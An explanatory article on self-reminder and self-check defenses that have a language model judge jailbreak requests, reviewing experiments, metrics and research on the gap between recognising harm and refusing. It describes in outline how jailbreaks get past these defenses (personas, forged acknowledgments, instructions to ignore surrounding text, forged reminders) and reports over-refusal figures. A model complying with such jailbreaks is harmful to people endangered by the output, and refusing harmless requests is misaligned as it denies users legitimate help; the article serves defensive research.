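# Self-reminder and self-check defenses: asking a language model to judge the requests it receives

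## Background: refusals, jailbreaks and who judges a request

Self-reminder and self-check defenses protect a large language model against misuse by having the model itself judge users' requests. A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one and appends it to the text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Their developers train them to refuse requests for dangerous help, but attackers keep finding wordings that get around the training. One common remedy is a separate model that inspects requests and replies. Self-reminders and self-checks instead leave the judgment of harm to the target model, which is the protected model that answers the user.

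### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on very large amounts of text, after which it will continue almost anything, including a harmful request. Developers then fine-tune it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using smaller and more carefully chosen material. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that some of this material pairs harmful requests with the safe replies the developer wants. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes this as the principal way of fine-tuning AI models. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical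 stock reply from a model trained to refuse: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

A model produces a refusal of this kind as it does any other output. Training made an apology the likely continuation of that sort of request, and no rule outside the model blocks the answer. The apology can become less likely when a request looks unlike the training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to refuse them too. This helps, but developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep looking for new failures.

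### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained model give help it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, defines a jailbreak's success formally. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P that the model M normally refuses, producing the jailbreak prompt P′ = T(P). The model returns a reply R = M(P′). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true, meaning that the reply fulfils the intent of the original request.

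The judge in this definition reads P rather than P′, because the transformation may change the wording so much that nobody could match the reply to the intent. A researcher running an experiment has P on file, but the defender of a live system sees only the disguised prompt P′ and then the reply R, and must infer the user's intent from them.

Attackers can transform a request in many ways. They can wrap it in fiction or role-play, encode or translate it, spread it over several turns of conversation, or use a computer search to find strings that make compliance more likely. Kumari, in *Explained*, an article in the Business Standard, traces these techniques to a tension between two of the model's objectives, following instructions and refusing harmful ones. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67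 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations, too many for any developer to train against individually.

### System prompts and defenses at run time

The deployer, the company or person who builds a product on a model, can usually give the model standing instructions in a system prompt. This prompt comes before the conversation, and the model treats it as more trustworthy than what the user types. A deployer can use it to set the tone of a customer-service bot, restrict its topics or add safety rules. The model still reads the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text. It learns to prioritize the system prompt through training, and Timm and colleagues advise developers to strengthen that priority so that users cannot switch off safety behavior by instruction. Some models have no system prompt. Zhang, Chen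 and colleagues (2026) therefore had to leave Google's Gemma-2-9B out of the self-reminder test in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, a comparison of 11 defenses on six open models.

Deployers add defenses while the model is in use, partly because they often have no other option. Xu and colleagues distinguish defenders who can see and change a model's internals from those who have access only to its inputs and outputs. The second group cannot retrain the model, but they can filter or change requests before the model receives them and replies after it produces them. Even defenders with full access have to fine-tune each model separately, which takes computing power, expertise and good data.

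The other reason is that training leaves gaps. The British government's AI Security Institute (2025) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, although the expert time needed was rising for certain models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 put together by an experienced attacker. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal jailbreaks in the random set and 385 in the expert set against Grok 4.5, compared with 18 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

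They think the two stronger results come from more than a year of work on layered defenses, which combine safety training with filters and monitors around the model. The test ran through the companies' public interfaces, so it cannot show whether the model's training, a filter or both blocked an attack.

### Counting successes and false alarms

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that succeed. They can count every reply that lacks a refusal as a success, or only replies that contain harmful help, and the two methods give different results.

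Suppose a researcher sends ten attack prompts and gets ten replies:

- four are plain refusals;
- one opens with an apology and then gives the dangerous instructions in full;
- three contain no apology, but ramble or offer only general safety advice;
- two give the instructions outright.

A program that searches for refusal phrases counts every reply without one as a success, so it finds five successes, an ASR of 50%. A model that grades the content of the replies finds three, the two that complied outright and the one that apologized but still complied, for an ASR of 30%.

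Both methods are in regular use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) relies mainly on a list of 30 refusal phrases, which allowed it to label about 215,000 replies at no cost. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), a grading model also reads the replies, and evasive or incoherent ones count as failed attacks even if they contain no refusal. The two methods can give very different results for the same attack. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) reports an attack success rate against GPT-4 of 96.4% by refusal phrases and 69.2% by a grading model. Comparing defenses from different papers is therefore of little use without knowing how each paper counted successful attacks.

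Grading models also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 replies and found 89% agreement. The graders wrongly reported a success for 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so a grader that is strict about what counts as a success can make a model look safer than it is. The attack success rate (ASR) also doesn't measure how useful a harmful answer is. Peng and colleagues point out that a dangerous-sounding reply full of factual errors raises the ASR without adding much danger.

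A defense that sorts text into harmful and harmless needs two further measures. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a check that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a check with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3% will catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests in every 100,000. It will also flag 2,997 harmless ones, so about 97% of its flags will be false alarms.

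Over-refusal occurs when a system refuses a user's legitimate request. It overlaps with the false positive rate of a check but differs from it, because a target can refuse a harmless question with no check in place, and a false alarm that is only logged does not cause a refusal. Zhang and colleagues count both full and partial refusals of safe prompts. They found more over-refusal on XSTest, a set of safe questions that deliberately contain sensitive words, than on 1,000 safe questions from real users. A system that rarely refuses everyday questions may therefore still over-refuse requests from pharmacists, novelists or security engineers, whose ordinary work can include alarming vocabulary.

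All of these figures also depend on what the attacker knew. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defense and designs the attack around it, so the attack can aim at the check as well as at the target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that run-time safeguards are imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them. Many experiments instead replay a fixed collection of prompts, some of them older than the defense. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks, which repeatedly query the live model to find a working prompt, because of their cost, and therefore present their test as a minimum bar. A low ASR against fixed prompts shows that a defense stops known attacks, but not how well it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

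### Four questions about the judge

Published classifications of defenses do not sort them by who does the judging. Xu and colleagues sort them by stage, from filters on the request to filters on the reply. Zhang and colleagues sort them by how they operate, and group Llama Guard with Self-Exam because both inspect the reply. But Llama Guard is a guard model, trained specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe, while Self-Exam has the target model examine its own output.

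1. Which weights judge? If the target's own weights do, the deployer has no second model to train or host, but the judge has had the same training as the target and may share its blind spots. Running a second copy of the target does not change this. A different model can make different mistakes, and may also be weaker than the target at reading what the target can read.

2. Is the judgment made in the answering response or in a separate call? In the answering response, the model writes its verdict, if it writes one at all, with the full jailbreak in front of it and the task of answering still ahead. A separate call starts afresh. The deployer can present the request as a quotation to assess, and ask for nothing except an assessment. This costs extra computation and sometimes extra waiting time.

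3. What text does the judge read: the request, the reply or both? A request is available before the target has written anything, so a check can stop it early, but the request may be in disguise. A reply shows what the target actually produced, though the check has to wait for it, and the reply may be in code too. Timm and colleagues add that a filter should see the earlier conversation, since an attacker can distribute harmful intent over several messages.

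4. Is the verdict enforced by the model's own next words or by code outside it? A model that has just written that a request is harmful will probably refuse, but only because refusal is then the likelier continuation. It can still go on to answer. Code outside the model can read the verdict and replace the reply with a fixed refusal every time. It does so just as reliably when the verdict is wrong.

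Most of these defenses use one of four designs. A self-reminder places a fixed safety instruction around the user's request, without asking for a separate verdict. A judge-then-answer prompt instructs the target model to state a judgment of the request and then answer, in one response. A self-check uses a separate call to the same model to judge a request or a reply. A separate screening model makes the same kind of judgment using different weights.

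| Design | Which weights judge? | Same response or separate call? | What text does the judge read? | What enforces the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | The target's | Same response, no stated verdict | Request | The target's next words |
| Judge-then-answer prompt | The target's | Same response, verdict first | Request | The target's next words |
| Self-check | The target's | Separate call | Request, reply or both | Code outside the model |
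| Separate screening model | Another model's | Separate call | Request, reply or both | Code outside the model |

Some systems do not fit a single row. Wang and colleagues run a shadow model, a second model instance that screens the request while the target prepares its answer. Their system belongs in the last row if the shadow model is tuned separately, but is a self-check run in parallel if the shadow model is a copy of the target.

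The target model may be able to judge requests itself. Timm and colleagues asked the models in their study whether the requests in the test set were harmful. In chemistry and explosives, the fields where outside experts had disagreed most about the requests, every model classified almost every request as harmful and refused it when it came without a jailbreak. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most requests in both fields when the requests were placed inside a suitable jailbreak. Relying on the target's judgment therefore saves a deployer the cost of a second model, but an attacker who can jailbreak the target may also be able to mislead its judgment.

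## Self-reminders: a safety instruction around the request

The simplest way to use the target model's own judgment is to put the same safety instruction around every request. Xie, Yi and colleagues introduced this method in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2023). Researchers still compare new defenses with it, although some now use its name for a different method.

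### The original design

The reminder has two parts, placed before and after the user's request. The first begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and continues with an instruction to answer responsibly. The second repeats the quoted sentence with "Remember" in front of it. A deployer can add both to any chat model without access to its weights or a second call to the model.

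Xie and colleagues took the idea from psychology. People use self-reminders, such as a note or a phrase they repeat to themselves, to keep to a behavior they have chosen. The researchers also drew on the 58 jailbreaks they studied, 57 of which gave ChatGPT a persona that did not have to follow its usual rules. They reasoned that if a user's text could put the model into such a role, text added around it could put the model into a responsible one.

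A person who writes themselves a reminder has already decided what to do, whereas the deployer writes a model's self-reminder and the model processes it as further input. Because the model states no verdict and there is no outside check, the reminder can work only by making a refusal a more likely continuation of the text.

### The 2023 experiment

Xie and colleagues started with 76 jailbreak prompts from a public website. They dropped two that needed manual changes for each task, and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time against ChatGPT without a defense. They combined each of these with ten harmful instructions, which gave 580 attack prompts. Five of the instructions asked for misinformation, such as a false story about a bank, and five asked for material such as phishing emails and blackmail letters. They tested four models five times each, with and without the reminder.

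The researchers counted successful attacks with two automatic methods. In the first, they added a request for a marker word to each harmful instruction, so that the word would appear if the model complied. In the second, they had ChatGPT classify each reply. The methods disagreed on about one in ten replies, and the researchers read those themselves. The *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”* reports that, on 400 replies the researchers had labeled by hand, the methods were right in more than 98% of the cases where they agreed.

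| Target model | ASR without reminder | ASR with reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

The researchers chose prompts that already worked on ChatGPT, so 67.21% overstates how often an arbitrary jailbreak would have succeeded against it. The figures for the other three models measure how well those attacks transferred. Comparing the two columns is more informative, because each model received the same attacks with and without the reminder.

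Requests for misinformation succeeded more often than the others, both with and without the reminder. Across the five instructions of each type, the reminder lowered ChatGPT's average ASR from 80.3% to 24.5% for misinformation and from 54.1% to 14.2% for the rest. The proportional reductions were similar, at about 70% and 74%. Xie and colleagues suggest that blackmail and phishing are easier to recognize because the requests contain telling words and developers may have given them priority in safety training.

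### Why the result for Vicuna matters

Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model, without much emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder can only remind a model of values it has already learned. The reminder uses the words "harmful" and "responsible" without defining them, so the target model has to rely on its training both to recognize which requests those words cover and to be likely to refuse them. The same reminder can therefore protect one model well and another hardly at all. A separate guard model would classify a request the same way whichever model it protected.

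Weak safety training may not be the whole explanation. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested handwritten safety prompts on eight open models with about 7 billion weights each. They sent harmful questions without jailbreaks and used a guard model to judge 20 sampled replies to each. Orca-2, one of the models without extensive safety training, complied with 54% of the questions without a safety prompt and 2% with the one Meta wrote for Llama-2. For a later version of Vicuna, compliance fell from 21% to 5%.

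So a model can learn enough from its other training to refuse plainly harmful questions when instructed to. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Vicuna had to do this while a jailbreak pushed it to comply. The protection a reminder gives therefore depends on both the attack and the model's training, and a deployer cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

### Position, tone and wording

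Xie and colleagues also tested each half of the reminder separately on ChatGPT. Neither worked as well as the two together, and the first half worked better than the second. The researchers suggest the first half worked better because training examples often set a model's role at the beginning of the text, so an instruction there does more to establish the context.

The beginning may not always be the better place for the safety text. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, found that their own safety text protected a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 better, and did less damage to ordinary answers, when they put it after the request.

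The reminder's tone made a smaller difference. Xie and colleagues compared their reminder with one that warned the model and one that praised it. All three worked, and the one with praise worked slightly better. Xie and colleagues relate this to research on classroom discipline, but a small difference on one version of ChatGPT is weak evidence that praise affects models and pupils similarly.

Rewriting the reminder helped more. The researchers started with six reminders, their own and five drafted by ChatGPT. They tested each on a separate set of 370 attack prompts, then showed GPT-4 five of the failures and asked it to explain why the reminder had failed and write an improved version. They repeated this up to ten times for each starting reminder, stopping early if the ASR fell below 5%. The best version had a clearly lower ASR than the handwritten reminder on the original test prompts.

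The winning text ends with an instruction to "refuse any requests that involve harmful or misleading content". The handwritten reminder doesn't mention refusal. Its instruction to answer the query responsibly allows an answer with a warning attached. The two texts differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the refusal instruction is why the winning text did better.

### Attacks that get past the reminder

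An attacker who knows about the reminder can try to cancel it. Xie and colleagues wrote two adaptive attacks that surrounded the jailbreak with instructions to ignore any text outside it. They found the reminder generally robust to both, though the success rate varied with the wording of the attack. This is a mild test, because the researchers wrote both attacks themselves and did not search for stronger wordings. A determined attacker could try thousands and keep the ones that work.

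The reminder did much worse in another experiment, which tested attacks meant to extract people's email addresses from ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues used 200 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails. Half were Enron's own addresses, which appear more often in the collection. The researchers counted an attack as successful if ChatGPT gave any address, and separately measured how often the address was correct.

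For the Enron addresses, the reminder cut the ASR of an ordinary jailbreak from 62.60% to 21.00%. It cut the ASR of a multistep jailbreak only from 93.20% to 80.00%, and the share of correct addresses from 56.00% to 46.40%. Xie and colleagues think the multistep jailbreak did better because it included a forged acknowledgment, a passage in which ChatGPT appeared to have already accepted its new role. After such a passage, further compliance is the more natural continuation, and the reminder's two general sentences about responsibility may not be enough to reverse that.

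### The cost to ordinary users

A self-reminder surrounds every request, so any side effects can reach every user. Xie and colleagues tested ChatGPT with the reminder on 12 standard language tasks, including translation, summarization and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Eight of the scores changed by less than one point. The largest fall, from 72.90% to 69.03%, was on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. ChatGPT reasoned more before answering when given the reminder, and the researchers think this led it to choose the neutral option too often. The extra reasoning may have helped on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the score rose from 79.88 to 82.64.

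None of these tests includes requests that sound dangerous, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. In their supplement, Xie and colleagues give a few examples of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to buy a gun legally in California. With the reminder, ChatGPT still answered them but added more warnings and statements about its responsibilities as an AI. The researchers acknowledge that users may find this repetitive and uninformative.

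Other experiments found larger losses in performance on ordinary instructions. Xiong and colleagues measured win rate, which is how often a grader preferred a model's answers over a reference model's. The self-reminder lowered Llama-2's win rate from 81.37% to 64.84%. Zheng and colleagues used a similar measure and found that Llama-2's official safety prompt reduced its win rate from 66% to 47%. For Vicuna, which had less safety training, the same prompt lowered the win rate only from 68% to 65%.

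A test with one correct answer per question can miss this damage, because a model can choose the right option and surround it with disclaimers. Graders of open-ended answers can take the disclaimers into account. Llama-2 was also already cautious, so an instruction to be more cautious may have added little protection while making it much less useful.

### What a safety prompt changes inside the model

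Zheng and colleagues considered two explanations for how such instructions work. A safety prompt might help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or the model might already distinguish them and the prompt might only make the model more likely to refuse.

To separate the two, they had GPT-3.5 generate pairs of harmful and harmless questions that shared a verb, such as constructing a false story and constructing a bridge. They checked the pairs by hand and selected 100 questions of each kind, similar in length, so that neither wording nor length would reveal which questions were harmful. They then examined the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. They used the last input token's hidden state in the final layer, which determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

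A hidden state x contains thousands of numbers. Zheng and colleagues reduced it to a few by finding the directions along which the hidden states varied most:

g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

Here a centers the data and the columns of V are the chosen directions. They then fitted a refusal score to the observed refusals:

f(x) = wᵀg(x) + b

The fitted probability of refusal is σ(f), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score f of 0 means a 50% chance of refusal, and higher scores mean a higher chance. The vector w gives the refusal direction, along which a hidden state moves as refusal becomes more likely.

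The results favored the second possibility. Even without a safety prompt, a straight line could largely separate the harmful questions from the harmless ones, and adding a prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. Three safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually partly along the refusal direction. Llama-2 refused 4% of the harmless questions without a safety prompt and 21% with its official one.

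A made-up example shows why such a blunt change can still protect a model. Suppose a harmful question has a refusal score of −1, which means a 27% chance of refusal, and a harmless one has a score of −5, or less than 1%. A safety prompt that adds 3 to both scores raises the chance of refusal to 88% for the harmful question and 12% for the harmless one. The model refuses both more often without getting better at telling them apart, and the harmful question's chance rises more because it started closer to refusal. If a jailbreak first lowers the harmful question's score to −6, the same prompt raises its chance of refusal to only 5%.

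This analysis is limited as evidence about self-reminders. The questions were plain, without jailbreaks, so it does not show whether the models could still separate harmful from harmless requests inside one. The safety prompts also came before the question instead of surrounding it. But the analysis is consistent with Xie and colleagues' results, where the reminder reduced both types of attack by similar proportions and left the difference between them in place.

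### Optimized safety prompts

If a handwritten safety prompt moves all requests toward refusal, a better one would move harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. Zheng and colleagues developed Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) to find such a prompt. DRO adjusts only the safety prompt, not the model's weights. It treats the prompt as a list of numbers, so the result need not correspond to actual words.

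For each training question, DRO compares the refusal score under the new prompt with the score under the original. If Δ is the difference between them, the main part of the training loss is:

- −log σ(Δ) for a harmful question, which gets smaller as the refusal score rises
- −log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless question, which gets smaller as the refusal score falls

A second part of the loss preserves the separation between harmful and harmless questions, and a third discourages changes to the rest of the hidden state, because those changes could make answers worse.

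Training used only the 200 paired questions. On 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used test set, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% without a safety prompt, 10.3% with Llama-2's handwritten prompt and 1.4% after DRO optimized that prompt. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 7.1% with the handwritten prompt to 2.0% with the optimized one. When the researchers added jailbreak strings that a computer search had found using Llama-2, the compliance rates were 54.1%, 13.3% and 3.1%, in the same order. They did not run a new search against the optimized prompts.

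When they also removed the refusal part of the loss and kept the part for recognizing harm, compliance on AdvBench went back up to 10.0%, almost the same as with the handwritten prompt. This is stronger evidence than the plots of hidden states, because the researchers changed the training and saw the behavior change with it. The improvement in these models came mostly from a stronger link from recognizing harm to refusing.

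Using DRO requires access to the model's internals. Xiong and colleagues instead searched for a readable text that anyone can paste after a request once the search is complete. Their program started with a handwritten instruction, had a language model produce variations, and repeatedly kept and recombined the best. It scored each candidate by how likely the model was to refuse a jailbreak and to answer a harmless request normally when the candidate was added. Across six kinds of attack on Llama-2, harmful replies fell from 51.5% without a defense to 6.3% with the self-reminder and 3.8% with the optimized text. The optimized text also kept the win rate at 82.98%, so most of the loss in win rate from the self-reminder was avoidable on this model.

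*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) describes a related method that trains two prompts, one that favors safe replies and one that favors obeying harmful instructions. The difference between their effects on the model's output then guides the reply. Like the self-reminder, all three methods change the text or numbers the target processes and leave the target to judge the request.

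### Newer kinds of model

Xie and colleagues tested models from 2023. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and have rewarded them heavily for reaching correct solutions. This training may make some of these models less responsive to safety instructions.

Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues (2026), in *MortalMATH*, tested this with harmless requests in dangerous situations. They combined ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's circumstances, from a noisy airport to a failed parachute, and recorded whether the model solved the problem or stopped to deal with the emergency. One of the five system prompts they tried told the model to "prioritize user safety above all else". In scenarios such as an overdose or the symptoms of a stroke, this instruction made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decline the algebra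 more often. It had little effect on the strongest reasoning models in the test, such as Qwen3-32B.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about self-reminders. The users asked for help with algebra, so the models had no harmful request to refuse. Most of the models were small, and none was among the most capable of 2026. Lanzeray and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it had no answer in the standard mathematical format, so a model that told the user to call an ambulance and then solved the equation counted as not refusing. They hypothesize that rewards for correct solutions caused the behavior. Their results are a reason to test a reminder on each reasoning model before relying on it.

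Diffusion language models, another new type, start with a row of blanks and fill in many positions at once, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested the 2023 reminder on three of them without changing its wording, so it still addressed each model as ChatGPT. On one, LLaDA-8B, it reduced the average ASR over nine kinds of attack from 63.29% to 28.41%, as judged by a grading model. Refusals of the safe but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest rose from 12.22% to 20.56%. Against an attack designed for the way diffusion models fill in blanks, the reminder lowered the ASR only slightly, from 97.14% to 94.86%.

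### Different methods under the same name

Recent research sometimes uses the name "self-reminder" for a different method from the one Xie and colleagues designed. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, cite the 2023 article for a comparison method they call Self-Reminder. In their version, the model repeatedly analyzes its earlier replies, writes feedback such as a summary of the attack or a new safety rule, and receives that feedback in later prompts. The original uses the same wording for every request and involves no analysis of earlier replies.

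Hu and Hooi also tested a plain safety prompt, called Defense Prompt, which is closer to the original. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an attack that uses nested fiction had an ASR of 25.7% without a defense, 21.3% with the safety prompt and 4.5% with the method they call Self-Reminder, according to a grading model. Treating the 4.5% as a result for the 2023 method would greatly overestimate the effect of a fixed instruction in this test.

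Hu and Hooi propose a defense that stores rules about past attacks, selects those relevant to a new request and turns them into a specific instruction to refuse or to answer with care. When they left out the last step and inserted the selected rules only as reminders, the attack success rate rose substantially on two small models. The target model may still fail to follow the specific instruction, but an instruction to refuse a particular request leaves it less to judge than a general reminder to be responsible.

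### Reminders sent only when a classifier fires

A deployer can also limit a reminder's side effects by adding it only to suspicious requests. Anthropic does this with its Claude chatbot. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page dated September 1, reproduces the model's English instructions, which say that Anthropic may send Claude reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is ...". The instructions list six kinds, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations, but do not specify which depend on a classifier.

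Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the system prompt for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to these prompts do not apply to developers who use Claude through the API.

A reminder that depends on a classifier does not fit the strict definition of a self-reminder, because a separate system has already judged the conversation. It also differs from ordinary screening, which can block the request. Here the classifier only determines whether Claude receives some extra text, and Claude's own weights still determine whether it refuses. A false alarm may therefore lead to a more cautious answer where a filter would have blocked the request, but Claude may still give a harmful reply when the alarm is correct.

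Reminders added mid-conversation can also be forged. Anthropic appends the long-conversation reminder to the user's message, and a user could type something that looks the same. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders will never loosen its restrictions or ask it to act against its values, and that it should treat tagged text in a user's message with caution. A forged reminder could still make Claude more careful, but that would do little to help someone attempting a jailbreak.

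The protection now depends on the classifier as well as on the reminder. If the classifier catches a share t of attacks, and the ASR is A₁ with the reminder and A₀ without it, the overall ASR is:

tA₁ + (1 − t)A₀

This assumes that the attacks the classifier misses are no more likely to succeed than the ones it catches. With the 2023 figures for ChatGPT and a classifier that catches 90% of attacks, the overall ASR would be about 24%, compared with 19% if every request carried the reminder. But if the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of harmless requests, the other 97% would reach the model without the reminder, and their answers would not change.

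## Why a model can recognise harm and still comply

With a self-reminder, the target model judges the request only implicitly. Judge-then-answer prompts and self-checks require an explicit judgment, which helps only if the model can recognise harmful requests that it would otherwise answer. Researchers have found many cases where a model can do this, but also some where it is worse at judging whether requests are harmful than at refusing harmful ones.

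### Measuring the gap

The discrimination-generation gap compares two ways of using one model on the same harmful prompts. In one, the model answers each prompt as usual. In the other, it only states whether the prompt is harmful. If D is the share it labels harmful and R is the share it refuses, the gap is:

G = D − R

Both rates must be measured on the same prompts. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 do not give a value for G, because the model judged the requests in plain form but answered them inside jailbreaks.

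Let a be the share of prompts that the model labels harmful but answers, and b the share that it refuses but labels harmless. The prompts on which verdict and reply agree cancel out, so:

G = a − b

A self-check adds protection only on the prompts in a, because the target already refuses those in b. A positive gap G guarantees that the check will stop some attacks, because a is at least as large as G. If G is zero or negative, the check helps only if the model happens to flag some of the prompts it fails to refuse.

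Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 jailbreak prompts and labels 70 harmful, including 35 of the 40 it refuses. It then answers 35 prompts that it labels harmful and refuses 5 that it doesn't, so a is 35%, b is 5% and G is 30 percentage points. A check that blocks every prompt the model labels harmful would cut the number answered from 60 to 25.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

*SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between identifying harm and refusing in seven models, using 500 jailbreak prompts. The prompts came from an attack that rewrites harmful requests and embeds them in harmless-looking tasks. Qwen2.5-72B labeled 100% of the prompts harmful but defended itself against only 21%, a gap of 79 points if every successful defense counts as a refusal. Almost all the models showed a marked gap.

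The researchers then used the model's verdicts to train its replies. Their method, Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization (SDGO), has the model judge both the request and its own reply, and converts the two verdicts into a reward:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

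The model also judges whether a safe reply is appropriate. If it judges that one is not, the reward changes sign, so a needless refusal of a harmless question earns −0.5. The model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. The training data included harmless requests inside the same jailbreak wrappers, which discourages the model from refusing anything that looks like an attack.

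After three rounds of training, the ASR over four kinds of attack fell from 34% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, as judged by a grading model. The 2023 self-reminder lowered it only to 11% and 41%. SDGO also lowered the ASR of two attacks that were absent from the training data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 32% to 4% for one and from 20% to 0% for the other. Refusals of the safe questions in XSTest rose by four percentage points for each model, to 10% and 6%.

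Ding and colleagues also report a "safety gap", but they add a and b, whereas the formula above subtracts b from a. Before training, a was 21% and b was 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, so their measure gives 36% and the formula gives 6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, their measure gives 68% and the formula gives 56 points. After training, a was 0% for both models, so a self-check would have had nothing left to catch in this test.

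A further experiment tested whether better judgment alone would make replies safer. The researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-7B on 2,520 examples of correctly labeled harmful requests. Its ASR on a second set of attacks fell only from 51% to 46%, and rose for one attack. Training the model to label harmful requests thus did little to make it refuse them. The same fine-tuning lowered the SDGO model's ASR from 3% to 0%, though that model had little room to improve.

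### Answering and checking with the same model

Wang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in the paper on SelfDefend, the shadow-model system. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two states, answering the user and checking the request, and tried two checking questions. For the direct question, the model had to point out any part of the request that violated its safety policies. For the intent question, it had to summarize what the user wanted, then judge the summary.

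The checker's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts it passes as safe. Wang and colleagues report that, with the better checking question for each model, GPT-3.5's median ASR was 2.29 times higher when answering prompts than when checking them, and GPT-4's was 8.00 times higher. The ten attacks in their results give medians of about 2.2 and 9.9, so the finding does not depend on the exact calculation. It may depend somewhat on the scoring, because the researchers scored most attacks by searching the answers for refusal phrases, which can overstate the ASR.

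The advantage disappeared in some conditions:

| Model and question | Attack prompts | ASR when answering | ASR when checking | ASR with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, intent | Human-written jailbreaks | 25.6% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | Human-written jailbreaks | 25.6% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-4, direct | Human-written jailbreaks | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5, intent | Harmful requests in Bengali | 39.3% | 52.0% | 20.3% |
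| GPT-4, direct | Harmful requests in Bengali | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.2% |

With the direct question, GPT-3.5 did worse as a checker than as an answerer on nine of the ten attacks and equally badly on the tenth. The same model did much better with the intent question, so the gap D depends on both the model and the question, and changing the question may change its sign.

The Bengali requests reversed the gap for both models, whichever question the researchers used. For these requests, GPT-4 graded whether an answer was unsafe, so a model that misunderstood a request could get credit for a harmless answer, while the same misunderstanding would count against it as a checker. Even with a negative gap, the check reduced GPT-4's ASR from 7.6% to 1.2%, because it caught most of the requests that GPT-4 had answered unsafely. The formula's split into a and b explains how this is possible.

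### Conflicting goals

One explanation is that following instructions can conflict with refusing harmful requests. According to Wang and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had earlier used a similar conflict, between a model's capabilities and its safety goals, to design jailbreaks. A jailbreak can make following instructions outweigh refusing when the model answers a request. If the model is instead asked to judge whether the request is harmful, it can identify the harm while still following its instructions.

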